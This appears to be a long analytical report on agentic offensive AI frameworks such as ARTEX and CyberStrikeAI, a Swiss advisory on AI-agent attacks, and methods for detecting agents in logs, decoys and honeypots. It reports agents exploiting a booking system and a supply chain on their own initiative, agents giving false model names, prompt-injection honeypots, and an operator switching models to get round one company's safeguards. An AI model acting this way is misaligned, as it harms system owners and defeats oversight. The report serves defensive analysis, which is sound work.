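Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) used the term "agentic offensive framework" in its title on 30 October, before the Swiss advisory. In September, Google's analysts wrote that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple chatbot prompts to agents. By the end of October, the analysts were advising on how to recover from intrusions that used ARTEX or similar software.

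### How the software works

An agentic offensive framework is a program that connects a language model to security tools. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, speaking to ABC News, compared the model to a car's engine and the software around it to the body and wheels. The framework passes the goal and the results so far to the model, runs the tool the model selects and returns the output. This cycle then repeats, as in the example of the joinery's webmail server.

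The work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | Language model | Conventional security tools | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Breaks the goal into tasks | – | Chooses the target and the aim |
| Look for weaknesses | Decides what to examine | List the target's services and possible flaws | Usually nothing |
| Select and run a tool | Picks a tool that suits the results so far | Send the requests and record the answers | May have to approve the step |
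| Evaluate the result | Judges whether the attempt worked | – | May check on progress |
| Continue or switch | Plans the next step or picks another method | – | May change the priorities |

Most of the tools in the third column are old. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) found that such frameworks use free, open-source scanners and search services that list devices on the internet. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard tools. A scanner might produce several hundred lines about one company, most of them harmless. Before AI agents, someone with experience had to pick out the few lines worth pursuing. The model now does this, so the software is useful to people who could not have done it themselves.

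ARTEX splits the model's work among several agents. According to Cisco Talos, a planner agent breaks the operator's objective into tasks and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph, a database that stores entries and the connections between them. A long intrusion produces far more text than a language model can handle at once, but the shared record lets a worker start from what the others have already found. If one worker discovers a forgotten test server and another finds a list of staff names, the planner can use both in the next task.

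These frameworks can succeed with known kinds of attack. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* attributes their results to persistence and to the number and breadth of their attempts, including follow-up requests that change according to the target's answers. A human tester with a week for a job has to skip most of the unlikely ideas, but an agent can try many of them because each attempt takes few resources.

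### How much do the operators do?

The best evidence of how attackers use ARTEX comes from ten installations that their operators had misconfigured, leaving the full databases open to anyone. Researchers at the security company Check Point found these installations and could read which models the operators had chosen, what they had asked for and what the agents then did. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes the databases, and *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results in more detail.

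In many cases the operators set a goal and then did little more than check on progress, ask whether the agents had got into a target, and occasionally change the priorities. In one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, or nearly 1,400 per objective, and recorded 230 findings.

The campaign made no money. According to Gibson, the agents sometimes mistook a successful server response for a successful theft. A server may confirm that it received a request even though no money has moved, and a person checking the account balance would have noticed. The agents recorded the 230 findings themselves, so the figure is not a confirmed count of break-ins.

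But some of the compromises were serious. Across the ten installations, agents ran their own code on other people's servers, got into exposed databases and obtained passwords or keys for cloud services. In one case, without an operator suggesting it, they carried out a *supply chain compromise*, an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier or software they rely on.

The operators mostly used Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. Three of the ten installations had American models. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only with an operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models. One company's safeguards therefore have a limited effect on a framework that can run on many different models.

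Ten installations are less than half a percent of the 2,557 systems on which Check Point found current or past traces of ARTEX, and they are not a random sample. Operators who leave a database publicly accessible may also supervise their agents less than others do. The campaigns in the databases were mostly opportunistic attempts to make money, whereas a group that wants a particular ministry's files might watch every step. The results show that an operator can leave nearly everything to the agents, but they don't show whether anyone did so in Switzerland.

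### ARTEX

A developer with the pseudonym Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Cisco Talos describes it as a tool for authorised security testing and says that criminals and groups that choose specific targets were both using it within weeks. Most of the known attackers are financially motivated criminals or groups with links to China. Their targets include banks, cryptocurrency firms, governments, telecoms companies and drug makers.

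ARTEX does not include software for controlling machines after a break-in, but operators can connect other tools to it. Cisco Talos found ARTEX on the same servers as a phishing toolkit and remote-control programs. Knowing that an attacker uses ARTEX therefore gives only a rough idea of what that attacker can do.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October and announced that the project's code would no longer be public. According to Gibson, this followed attacks with ARTEX on South Korean banks. The developer's aim was to limit misuse, according to OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

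By then many people already had the code. ARTEX had been *open source*, so anyone could download, copy and change it. Programmers call a separately developed copy a *fork*. Removing the original project does not delete its forks or the copies on people's own computers. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day the original disappeared, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). By 24 November that translation alone had more than 6,900 forks. Other people renamed the program, for example as ScopeWeaver.

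The article's title suggests that the removal failed, and it did not stop new ARTEX consoles from appearing. These consoles are the web pages from which operators control their agents. The security company Intezer counted 8,427 of them between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal.

It is harder to say whether the removal made things worse. Subtracting the two figures shows that 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. Fewer than ten a week had appeared in August, so most of them probably date from September and early October. ARTEX was therefore already spreading quickly when the developer withdrew it. The English translation and press coverage of the attacks might have driven the later growth even if the original had stayed online.

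### CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, bought the open-source project CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew it about two months later because attackers were abusing it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported this on 30 November, six days after the Swiss advisory came out. The original ARTEX project had been gone from GitHub for more than six weeks by the time of the advisory.

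CyberStrikeAI's makers described it as a workspace that combines planning, execution, human oversight and a record of the evidence. They told users to run it only on systems they owned or had permission to test, but the software did not enforce this. The security company Kaspersky described attackers who used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. The agents worked mainly after the initial break-in and went on to take over the victims' entire network domains, which manage an organisation's accounts and computers.

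The phrase "with the assistance of an AI agent" in the Swiss announcements could describe an attack in which a person got in by ordinary means and then started an agent inside the network, as in the Kaspersky case.

ThreatBook deleted CyberStrikeAI from GitHub and similar sites, but the project already had more than 1,300 forks, and independent copies are still available. The company advised users to question the safety of these copies, which is reasonable advice for honest testers because whoever maintains a copy can add hidden functions. The deletion took the official version away from people who follow the rules without stopping criminals from using a fork.

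Attackers can also use other frameworks. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins with Cairn, an open-source framework. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI. It also describes Hephaestus, which an operator can control entirely through the messaging app Telegram. An attacker who lost access to ARTEX could probably replace it within a day.

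### Why defenders run the same software

Penetration testers and criminals can both use an AI agent to find a guessable password on a company's remote-access page, but a tester reports the password so that the company can change it. The Swiss NCSC's recommendations include regular penetration tests, by the organisation itself or an outside specialist, but do not mention using AI tools for them.

The main reason to test with an agent is cost. A small company might change its systems every month but pay for a human test only once a year, so most changes go untested for a long time. An agent could repeat the test after each change. OffSeq's summary of Unit 42's report recommends that organisations run the same frameworks on their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find before an attacker can use them. The paid test in the Swiss postal sector showed that this can work.

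There are several reasons for caution:

- The agent may be wrong. An attacker can ignore a hundred false findings if one real one lets him in, but a defender has to spend time checking all of them.
- The test can do damage. An agent that sends large numbers of requests to a working system may slow it down or change data in it.
- The framework itself needs protection. TrustedSec warns that running one creates a new point of attack, and the ten open databases that Check Point found are a good illustration. A tester's database could contain a complete list of the client's weaknesses.
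- Finding a flaw does not fix it. The joinery could learn in an hour that its webmail server needs an update and still have nobody to install it before Monday.

The last point favours attackers, because they can use a flaw as soon as the agent finds it, while defenders still have to fix it. But attackers will run the software whether or not defenders do, so a company that refuses to use it gains no protection and doesn't learn about the flaws it would have found.

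### Four counts of ARTEX

Several companies have tried to measure how widely people use ARTEX by looking for its consoles on the internet. A scanning service visits huge numbers of internet addresses and records what each one shows. ARTEX consoles, including most renamed versions, display the same small browser icon, so researchers can search the records for it. This search finds only consoles that their operators have left visible to strangers.

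Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an exposed console. Lake (2026) published the count in *ARTEX* on 5 November.

| Source | Period | What the company counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, in Lake | Published 5 November | Machines with an exposed console | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | Systems with a console, past or present | 2,557, of which 1,608 were live |
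| Unit 42, in OffSeq | Published 11 November | ARTEX hosts on the internet | More than 600 |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | Every address that showed a console at any time | 8,427, of which about 4,200 were online in the last week |

Censys and Check Point published in the same week, and their figures for live consoles are within about 10% of each other. Intezer's total is much larger, mainly because it counts consoles seen over almost six months, including some that have since gone offline. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less.

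Unit 42's figure differs from the others. OffSeq gives more than 600 hosts for ARTEX and more than 1,300 for CyberStrikeAI, whereas The Hacker News, using Intezer's data, calls ARTEX the most widely deployed framework of its kind by a wide margin. Timing may explain the difference. Intezer had seen only 831 ARTEX consoles in total by 8 October, so Unit 42 could have counted about 600 around then and published the figure a month later. Unit 42 and Intezer may also have used different signs to recognise the programs.

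All four counts include only consoles that scanning services can detect. Check Point expects that many more run behind firewalls or inside local networks. Many of the counted consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, as The Hacker News acknowledges, and nobody has published an estimate of the share that belongs to criminals.

#### The companies' commercial interests

Check Point, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell products that defend against attacks, and Censys sells the scanning data that counts like these depend on. All four earn more if customers worry about ARTEX. A week after the Censys count, Lake (2026) argued in *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* that companies need threat information from first-hand internet scanning, which Censys offers. The page with Dekel and Fakterman's report lists 15 related Palo Alto Networks products and services above the text.

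The companies' commercial interest is more likely to affect their predictions than their numbers. Any company with similar data can repeat a count of consoles, and the two counts from early November roughly agree. Check Point also reported that a campaign with 292 objectives earned nothing, which is unlikely to help it sell firewalls. Cisco Talos considers it "highly likely" that future attacks with these frameworks will end in data theft and ransomware without a human taking part. It may be right, but Cisco sells protection against both, so this forecast deserves less weight than what the company has observed.

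### What "almost doubled" could mean

The Swiss NCSC said the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had "almost doubled since October 2026", but it did not give the counts, its method or a source.

It is unclear whether the count of "AI agents" refers to products, installed copies of those products, or the individual agents each copy runs. Installed copies with a visible console seem the most likely, because that is what security companies measure. The advisory also presents the increase as a sign that the tools are becoming more common, which fits a count of copies better than a count of products.

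The office's figure is lower than Intezer's, whose running total for ARTEX rose from 831 on 8 October to 8,427 on 24 November. But a running total can only go up, so it is a poor measure of how many consoles are online at one time.

The office's claim fits the number of live consoles better. About 4,200 were online at some point in the last week of Intezer's data. Between 900 and 1,300 new ones were appearing each week, so roughly 3,000 of the 4,200 must have been older, and a scan at the start of that week would have found at most about that many. Censys and Check Point had found around 1,500 at the beginning of the month. "Almost doubled" would be about right if the office counted live ARTEX consoles and meant "since the end of October". This calculation mixes data from different scanning services, so it shows only that the claim is plausible.

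The office may instead have added several tools together, in which case the total could double while one tool grew much faster. If the starting counts matched Unit 42's figures, there were 600 ARTEX hosts and 1,300 CyberStrikeAI hosts, or 1,900 in all. If CyberStrikeAI then stayed level, the total would double once ARTEX reached 2,500 hosts, more than four times its original number.

On any of these readings, the office was counting software, not attacks, contrary to Inside IT's subheading. A console may belong to a student who tried it for an evening or run a campaign with hundreds of objectives. An operator who changes servers every week adds an address to Intezer's total each time without attacking anyone new. The advisory also doesn't limit the figure to Switzerland, and an attacker's server can be in any country.

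The fast growth in visible consoles still suggests that more people are using them for attacks. The office also writes that growing use leads to more frequent and faster attacks with a "correspondingly higher success rate". It is reasonable to expect more frequent attacks, but a higher success rate does not follow from the number of consoles. The rate could even fall if many of the new operators are beginners who point an agent at whatever they can find.

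## How can investigators tell that an AI agent was used?

The NCSC describes the Swiss cases as confirmed, but it has not explained how it established that the attackers used AI. In its advisory of 24 November, it mentions only that it gives critical infrastructure operators technical indicators for detecting such tools. In December it told the press the sectors and outcomes, but again did not explain its method.

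Technical indicators are usually things an organisation can search for in its logs, such as internet addresses that attackers have used or the names of files they leave behind. The office has a good reason not to publish them, because attackers could then change them. But it could describe the type of evidence without helping attackers, for example by reporting how many cases rest on a known server address and how many on the victim's own impression.

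The advisory states that the attackers used "Agentic Offensive Frameworks", a specific kind of software. That would be an odd conclusion to draw from speed alone, so the office's analysts may have recognised a particular tool. But "confirmed" could also mean only that they found a victim's account convincing.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Investigators may want to know whether the attackers used an AI agent, how much the agent did on its own, and who was behind the attack. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

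| Evidence | Was an AI agent used? | How much did it do unaided? | Who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own session records | Close to proof | Usually clear | Sometimes a pseudonym |
| An AI company's usage records | Close to proof, for that company's models | Often clear | Perhaps an account or a payment |
| Traffic from a server known to run such a tool | Likely | Unclear | Unclear |
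| Traces of the tool on the victim's system | Likely, sometimes close to proof | Rarely clear | Unclear |
| Speed and pattern of actions in the victim's logs | Possible | Rarely clear | Unclear |

The attacker's own records are the most informative evidence, but investigators usually get them by luck. In July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hacker had started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed target lists, attack scripts, command history and full logs of the AI sessions.

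Those records showed that the agent looked for targets, collected attack tools and started attacks without human intervention. They also showed that its attempt to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, failed, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The confirmed break-ins were done manually. A victim with only its own logs could have found the agent's scan, then the break-in, and wrongly concluded that the agent had done both. Unit 42 learned two pseudonyms, knaithe and KnYuan, but these alone don't establish a name or address.

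An AI company can see what its customers ask its models to do, which is how Anthropic uncovered a 2025 espionage campaign. But only the company whose model the attackers used has records of their requests. Most operators in Check Point's ARTEX sample preferred Chinese models, so a Swiss investigator might have to ask a company in China for help. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own hardware leave no usage records with any AI company.

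Traffic from a known ARTEX server is easier to check, because security companies keep lists of visible consoles. The date of the traffic matters, because many consoles disappear within days and someone else may then rent the same address. Some of these servers also hold other attack software, which a person could have used instead of ARTEX. An unlisted address does not rule out an agent. Cisco Talos found that agent frameworks can send their traffic through *residential proxies*, which make it appear to come from an ordinary household.

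Traces on the victim's system can be more distinctive. After an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responders worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, according to the training organisation SANS. The events were full of "agent monologues", passages in which a model writes out its reasoning, which an ordinary script does not do. They also included the agent's test code, which was unintentionally misleading because it looked like a *rootkit*, software that hides an intruder's presence.

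Speed is the weakest of the five signs. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that the FBI found some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. An experienced person exploiting a known vulnerability could sometimes do the same. The FBI also called ARTEX traffic noisy, but many conventional scanners produce noisy traffic too.

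Published guidance differs on what speed of activity suggests an AI agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) associates autonomous AI with thousands of tasks in milliseconds. The security company LimaCharlie describes agents as faster than people but slower than scripts, with irregular pauses and changes of approach when something fails. LimaCharlie's description seems closer to how these programs work, since a model needs time to process each result before choosing the next step. But the tools an agent starts can send thousands of requests a second, so one attack may show both patterns.

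Timing is also a poor guide to how much of the work a person did. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that human-directed AI has a recognisable rhythm, in which the operator gives a command, waits for the result and gives another. From the victim's side, a four-minute pause could be an operator reading the output or a slow model generating a long answer.

### The log evidence from Lugano

The university in Lugano is the only Swiss victim whose reasoning is public. According to Netzwoche, its operating director, Alan Valnegri, told SRF that the attack appeared automated because the system logs showed that the attacker had accessed all the files at the same time.

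This is good evidence of automation, because a person would open the documents one after another and need a long time to get through the attachments of thousands of applicants.

Copying many files quickly is not good evidence that an AI agent was used. A human intruder who has found the right folder can copy everything in it with one command, and a ten-line script can request document 1, document 2 and so on as fast as the server responds. An AI agent would probably do the same, because agents use ordinary tools for routine work, so the log entries could be identical.

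How much a trace should change an investigator's mind depends on how much more often it occurs with an agent than without one:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace if an agent was used) / P(trace if no agent was used)

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% chance that an agent was involved. If 90% of data thefts with agents and 80% of those without them involve simultaneous copying, finding it raises the chance to only 22%. Now suppose the logs show an attacker reading an unusual error message and responding with a request that fits it. If this happens in 60% of attacks with agents and 5% of those without them, it would raise the same 20% to 75%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for attacks like this.

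The period before the copying is therefore more useful than the copying itself. Several things could help to separate an agent from a script:

- **Failed attempts.** Requests that change to suit each error point away from a simple script, although they could also come from a skilled person.
- **Other victims.** If other users of the same form software received identical requests in the same order, a script becomes more likely.
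- **The source address.** The university could check whether the address belonged to a visible agent console on 9 or 17 November.
- **Leftover text.** A comment or file in which a model explains its plan would be much stronger evidence than any timing.

The university has not said publicly whether it found any of these. Valnegri first blamed AI agents before the forensic analysis was finished, and in December Netzwoche used the vaguer phrase "automated agent", which could also describe a simple bot. Valnegri may be right, and the outside specialists may have unreleased evidence. But the published reasoning shows only that there was automation, which may or may not have involved AI.

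### How well detection works in experiments

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) comes closest to testing whether investigators can tell an agent from a script. The study was about detecting unauthorised AI agents on company computers, and it compared 12 agents with 9 harmless workloads. Some of the workloads were "twins", ordinary programs that behaved like an agent but contacted a different remote service.

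Two sets of rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Each wrongly flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads; one caught 9 of the 12 agents and the other caught 10. A detector that could also identify the remote service caught all 12 with no false alarms. The sample is tiny, so its perfect score may not hold in a larger test, but it clearly did better because contact with an AI service was the best sign of an agent.

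A hacked organisation usually can't see the connection between the attacker's agent and its AI model. The agent runs on the attacker's server and connects to the model from there, so only the agent's requests to the victim's systems reach the victim. An exception would be an agent that the attacker installs inside the victim's network after breaking in.

#### Agents that use a web browser

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab et al., 2026) compared people, bots and AI agents on websites, using more than 14,000 human sessions, 5,000 simulated bot samples and 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a browser. A detector with only two categories, "human" and "bot", classified 39.1% of the agents as human, and a second design classified 34.5% as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors missed no agents, even after the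 agents replayed real people's mouse movements.

The result is of limited use to investigators. The researchers traced the signal to Playwright, the software that controlled the browser, rather than to AI reasoning. Playwright does not produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. An ordinary script that uses Playwright might look the same, but the study did not test this because its bots were statistical simulations. The people were also solving CAPTCHAs while the agents filled in forms and read pages, so part of the difference may come from the task.

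*FP-Agent* (2026) compared people and seven browsing agents on the same three tasks, including booking a flight. Typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour distinguished the agents from people and from one another. Technical details of the browser helped less when several agents shared them. But many attacks never involve a browser, so investigators may have no mouse movements to examine.

#### Decoys that attract agents

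A *honeypot* is a decoy system that records whoever attacks it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) described deliberately weak servers with hidden instructions that a language model might follow, a technique called *prompt injection*. It also used a timing test. An ordinary script would not understand the instructions, while a person might understand them but respond more slowly than a model.

The public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* lists about 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential AI agents and 3 confirmed agents that passed both tests. These counts are minimums because the project doesn't count agents that ignore the hidden instruction, and it has no independent way to check how many it missed.

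Newer decoys work without hidden instructions. For *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built fake services that offer passwords and keys as bait. To get them, a visitor has to name the model it uses and, on some of the services, write short texts such as a maintenance note. The researchers attacked these services with 15 language models, using several agent frameworks and seven goals, and then tried to identify the model from the answers.

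Written answers can help investigators recognise an AI agent. In one recorded run, an agent using the model Kimi-K3 submitted five paragraphs of plausible maintenance notes in 28 seconds, including a new version of one that the decoy had rejected. A person could hardly type that fast, and a conventional script would not have had suitable text ready for an unfamiliar request.

On the two services that collected both names and text, the method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. Using the text alone, it was right in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. In a smaller test with six models, the researchers told the agents to give a false name. Accuracy based on the stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on the writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

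Agents also gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, without being told to lie. Of the 15 models, 13 falsely claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model. Finding that name in a server log is therefore not enough to conclude that the attacker was an Anthropic customer.

Every attacker in the experiment was an AI agent, so these error rates measure how often the method confuses one model with another. The researchers did not measure how often it would mistake a person or a script for an agent, which means the rates do not apply to the Swiss office's question of whether an agent was used. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study that identifies the model behind a browsing agent, likewise assumes that the visitor is already known to be an agent.

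The method also needs a decoy in place before the attack. A normal webmail server asks only for a username and password, and nobody can recognise a model's writing style from those. Organisations that want better evidence could set up decoys now, and SANS recommends fake accounts and passwords for this purpose. Anyone who uses one is almost certainly an intruder, but could be a human rather than an AI.

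### Identifying the tool does not identify the attacker

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish between what carried out an attack and who was behind it. Their decoys can identify a model and the framework around it, but thousands of people may use the same combination.

ARTEX, for example, has many unrelated users. Even if the Swiss NCSC found it in all six attacks on cantonal authorities, the attacks could have come from one attacker or from several with no connection to each other.

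AI agents may make attackers harder to identify. Investigators have often linked attacks through the attacker's habits, such as a favourite order of commands or a repeated spelling mistake. When an agent chooses the commands, many of these patterns come from the model, so two unrelated attackers who use the same framework can look like one group. Investigators can link attacks more reliably through things the operator supplies, such as a reused password, a server rented for several attacks or the instructions given to the agent. They would normally need access to the attacker's server to read those instructions.

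### Miscounting in both directions

Investigators can overcount AI attacks if they treat fast or adaptable behaviour as proof. The security company Sophos found that harmless AI coding agents now trigger alerts meant for intruders. In one case, an agent tried to download the Python programming language from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When security software blocked the attempt, the agent tried several variations and then a second tool, which the software also blocked. Changing methods after a failure used to be a useful sign of a human intruder. It could now come from an employee's coding assistant, and an organisation that has just read a warning about AI attacks might report it as an attack.

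A test with a low error rate can also produce mostly false alarms when very few interactions come from AI agents. If a test wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the 16.6 million interactions with Palisade Research's decoys, it would produce about 166 false alarms, compared with three confirmed agents. Operators who search months of logs for the Swiss office's indicators could have the same problem unless someone checks each match by hand.

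Other mistakes make the count too low. An agent that runs a common scanner and then tries a list of default passwords leaves much the same log entries as a person or a script. If it gets in on the second attempt, its actions may be too few to show a pattern. Decoys miss agents that avoid them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent recognised 19% of open-source honeypots without hints about what to look for and 97% with them. Many small companies keep their logs only briefly or never read them, so an attack on the joinery's webmail server might leave nothing to investigate by the time anyone asks about AI.

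## Can an AI agent break into a system that has no flaw?

Schütz told SRF that even an AI agent "cannot get into a system" that has no vulnerability, according to YAC News. He made the remark in his first interview about the Swiss cases. The Next Web used part of the quotation in the page title of Constantin's article to say that AI agents cannot get in "without a flaw".

SRF broadcasts in German, so both English versions are probably translations. Schütz may have said *Schwachstelle*, the usual German word for a vulnerability. It literally means "weak spot", and people also use it for a gullible colleague or an unlocked side door. "Flaw" sounds more like a defect that somebody should have repaired. The claim is much easier to defend if it also covers gullible people and unlocked doors.

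### What the argument assumes

Taken alone, the remark means only that an intruder needs a weakness to break in. A weakness may never lead to a break-in, and attackers can harm even a system that has none, for example by flooding a website with so many requests that customers can't reach it.

The remark is reassuring only as part of a longer argument:

1. Every intrusion needs a weakness.
2. AI agents use the same weaknesses that human attackers use.
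3. Operators can find and close those weaknesses.
4. Operators can therefore still defend themselves against AI agents.

Schütz's sentence contains only the first step. The rest is a reconstruction, although other official statements support parts of it. The Swiss NCSC wrote in its advisory that AI greatly increases the speed of common attack methods, which suggests that most of the methods are not new. Britain's NCSC published an alert on the same day. According to Radar Digital's *Switzerland confirms first attacks with AI agents* (2026), the British agency had seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, but thought the main change was in speed, persistence and low cost, and not necessarily in new techniques. That wording allows for some new techniques, so the second step describes typical attacks and may not hold for all of them.

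The advisory's recommendations depend on operators being able to find and close the weaknesses, though it does not state this outright. Telling a company to test its systems and install updates would have little point if neither removed any weaknesses.

### Speed is no substitute for a weakness

Passwords illustrate what Schütz probably meant. Suppose the joinery's webmail program has no programming errors, and its only password consists of 12 random letters and digits. Counting capitals, each character has 62 possible values, which gives 62¹² possible passwords, or about 3.2 × 10²¹. An agent that tries 1,000 passwords a second would need about 51 billion years on average to find the right one. An agent a thousand times faster would still need 51 million years.

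The slower agent can try 500 common default passwords in half a second, so it could get in quickly if the joinery still uses the password from the manual.

An agent's speed therefore makes an existing weakness much more dangerous but is almost no help against a system without one, so AI can't get through every defence by computing power alone. But the calculation assumes that guessing is the only way in, and attackers usually have others.

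### Six ways in

The table compares six common ways into a system. In it, a "known, fixable defect" is one in the operator's own system that the operator or the software's maker knows about and can repair.

| Way in | Where the weakness is | Known, fixable defect? | What the operator could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default password | The operator's settings | Yes | Change it |
| Known vulnerability, patch not installed | Software the operator runs | Yes | Install the patch |
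| Zero-day | Software the operator runs | No | Limit who can reach the system |
| Stolen valid password | Often another company's system | No | Require a second proof of identity |
| Deceived employee | A person's judgement, or a rule that lets one person approve too much | No | Train staff and require a second approval |
| Compromised supplier | The supplier's system | No | Limit what the supplier can reach |

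Schütz's claim is strongest for default passwords and missing patches. Once an operator has changed the password and installed the patch, an agent can't use those flaws to get in, however fast it works.

A stolen password is a harder case. In its December report, Netzwoche mentioned that a security researcher had found an unprotected database of around two billion login credentials. Suppose the joinery's bookkeeper uses the same password for webmail and an online shop, and the shop's customer data end up in a collection like this. An agent could then log in to the webmail at the first attempt. The webmail program would be working as intended, because the password is correct. The serious weakness would be in the shop or in the bookkeeper's reuse of the password.

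The joinery did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and this can reasonably be called a flaw in its set-up. But criminals can get around codes too. In a report on the second half of 2025, BACS described continued campaigns of *real-time phishing*, in which a fraudster enters the victim's details on the real website while the victim is still typing them into a fake one. A code valid for 30 seconds lasts long enough for this. Passkeys resist it because they work only on the genuine site, so the operator's choice of login method still matters.

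Attackers can deceive people without exploiting a technical flaw. BACS also described "double phishing", in which attackers phone people who have just been phished and defraud them again. The call is presumably convincing because the victims are worried and half expect to hear from their bank. An AI agent that learns of the first fraud from a stolen mailbox could prepare the second within minutes.

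The line between deceiving an employee and exploiting a program is also becoming less clear. it-sa 365 (2026) reports that attackers took over Instagram accounts, including those of prominent US politicians, by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. The article describes this as exploiting a vulnerability in the account recovery system. If a human support clerk had agreed to the same request, most people would have said the attackers fooled the clerk. When a company replaces the clerk with a chatbot, people may therefore classify the same problem as a software flaw rather than a staff training problem.

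Finally, an intruder who has broken into an IT provider may be able to use the provider's remote connection to its customers. A customer can be exposed this way even if everything on its own side is up to date, because it deliberately gave access to a provider that had a weakness.

### A claim that is either safe or informative

In the broad sense, a flaw is anything that lets an intruder in. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) explains that, in security standards' terms, a threat becomes an attack only when it meets a weakness. It gives sending a phishing email as an example of an attack, so the weakness doesn't have to be in a computer.

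With this meaning, all six ways of getting in involve a flaw, and Schütz is right almost by definition. If an intruder gets in with a stolen password, the flaw was the lack of a second check. If the intruder gets past that check too, the flaw was the type of check. No break-in could count against the claim, because every break-in is treated as proof of a flaw. But this doesn't help an operator find out whether its webmail server is safe now, because the operator can establish that the server had no flaw only by waiting to see whether anyone gets in.

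In the narrow sense, a flaw is a known defect that someone can fix. With that definition, the last four rows of the table are exceptions to the claim's otherwise useful prediction that an operator is safe from AI agents once it has repaired every known defect.

The usual technical meaning of "vulnerability" lies between the two. It covers any weakness in software or its set-up, known or unknown, so it includes the zero-day but not the deceived employee. The claim has fewer exceptions on this reading than on the narrow one, but the operator still can't check whether its system is free of such weaknesses.

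This ambiguity is the main problem with the longer argument. "Every intrusion needs a weakness" is certain only if "weakness" has its broad sense, while "operators can find and close those weaknesses" is plausible only if it has the narrow one. A reader who misses this change in meaning will conclude that operators can prevent every intrusion, which neither sentence supports.

An operator may be able to fix any single weakness it examines but not all of them at once. According to a document from the Swiss Parliament, the IT systems behind services such as energy supply and medical care are so complex that their weaknesses are hard to recognise in time. A canton with several hundred programs, some of them very old, has this problem whether or not its attackers use AI.

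### When AI finds the flaw first

A flaw can be unknown to the operator but known to the software's maker, unknown to both, or unknown to everyone until an AI system finds it. These three cases have different implications for the premise that operators can find and close weaknesses.

The paid test in the Swiss postal sector probably belongs to the first kind. Outsiders with an AI agent apparently found a weakness that the operator had missed. It could have been anything from a forgotten test account to a new error in a widely used product.

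An Australian case went further, because nobody had set out to test or attack anything. Netzwoche's *KI-Agent hackt Buchungssystem auf eigene Faust* (2026) reports that an AI agent pursuing an ordinary goal came upon a vulnerability in a booking system, exploited it on its own initiative and tampered with another person's reservation. Even if the system's maker already planned to fix the flaw, its customers now have to reckon with attacks by agents that are only trying to make a booking.

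More serious evidence comes from two AI laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026, after a warning from the US National Security Agency, they disclosed that they had used new AI models to discover weaknesses in encryption methods in current use, according to Inside IT. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A weakness in an encryption method can affect every product that uses the method, including products with no programming mistakes.

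A penetration test of the joinery's webmail server would not have found such a weakness, and installing every available update would not have fixed it. Cryptographers first have to agree on a safer method, and software makers have to build it in before the joinery gets an update to install. How much an attacker could do in the meantime depends on the weakness. For example, someone who can read encrypted messages can't necessarily log in to the server, although the messages may contain a password.

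None of this shows that criminals are using flaws that AI discovered. A laboratory that announces a flaw is trying to get it fixed, and the models it used may not be available to the public. The Swiss office has not reported a zero-day in any of its cases, and the university in Lugano has not said whether a patch existed for the flaw in its form software. A zero-day would be hard to recognise, since victims often can't tell which flaw an intruder used.

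AI may also help attackers use flaws that operators already know about but consider minor. AFM's *Faster AI attacks call for greater resilience* (2026), a warning from the Dutch financial markets regulator, points out that advanced models can speed up identifying vulnerabilities and combining them. For example, the joinery's webmail program might reveal which usernames exist and also allow unlimited login attempts. A busy administrator could reasonably postpone fixing either problem, but an agent that notices both can use the first to list real users and the second to keep guessing their passwords.

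### Does AI discovery favour attackers?

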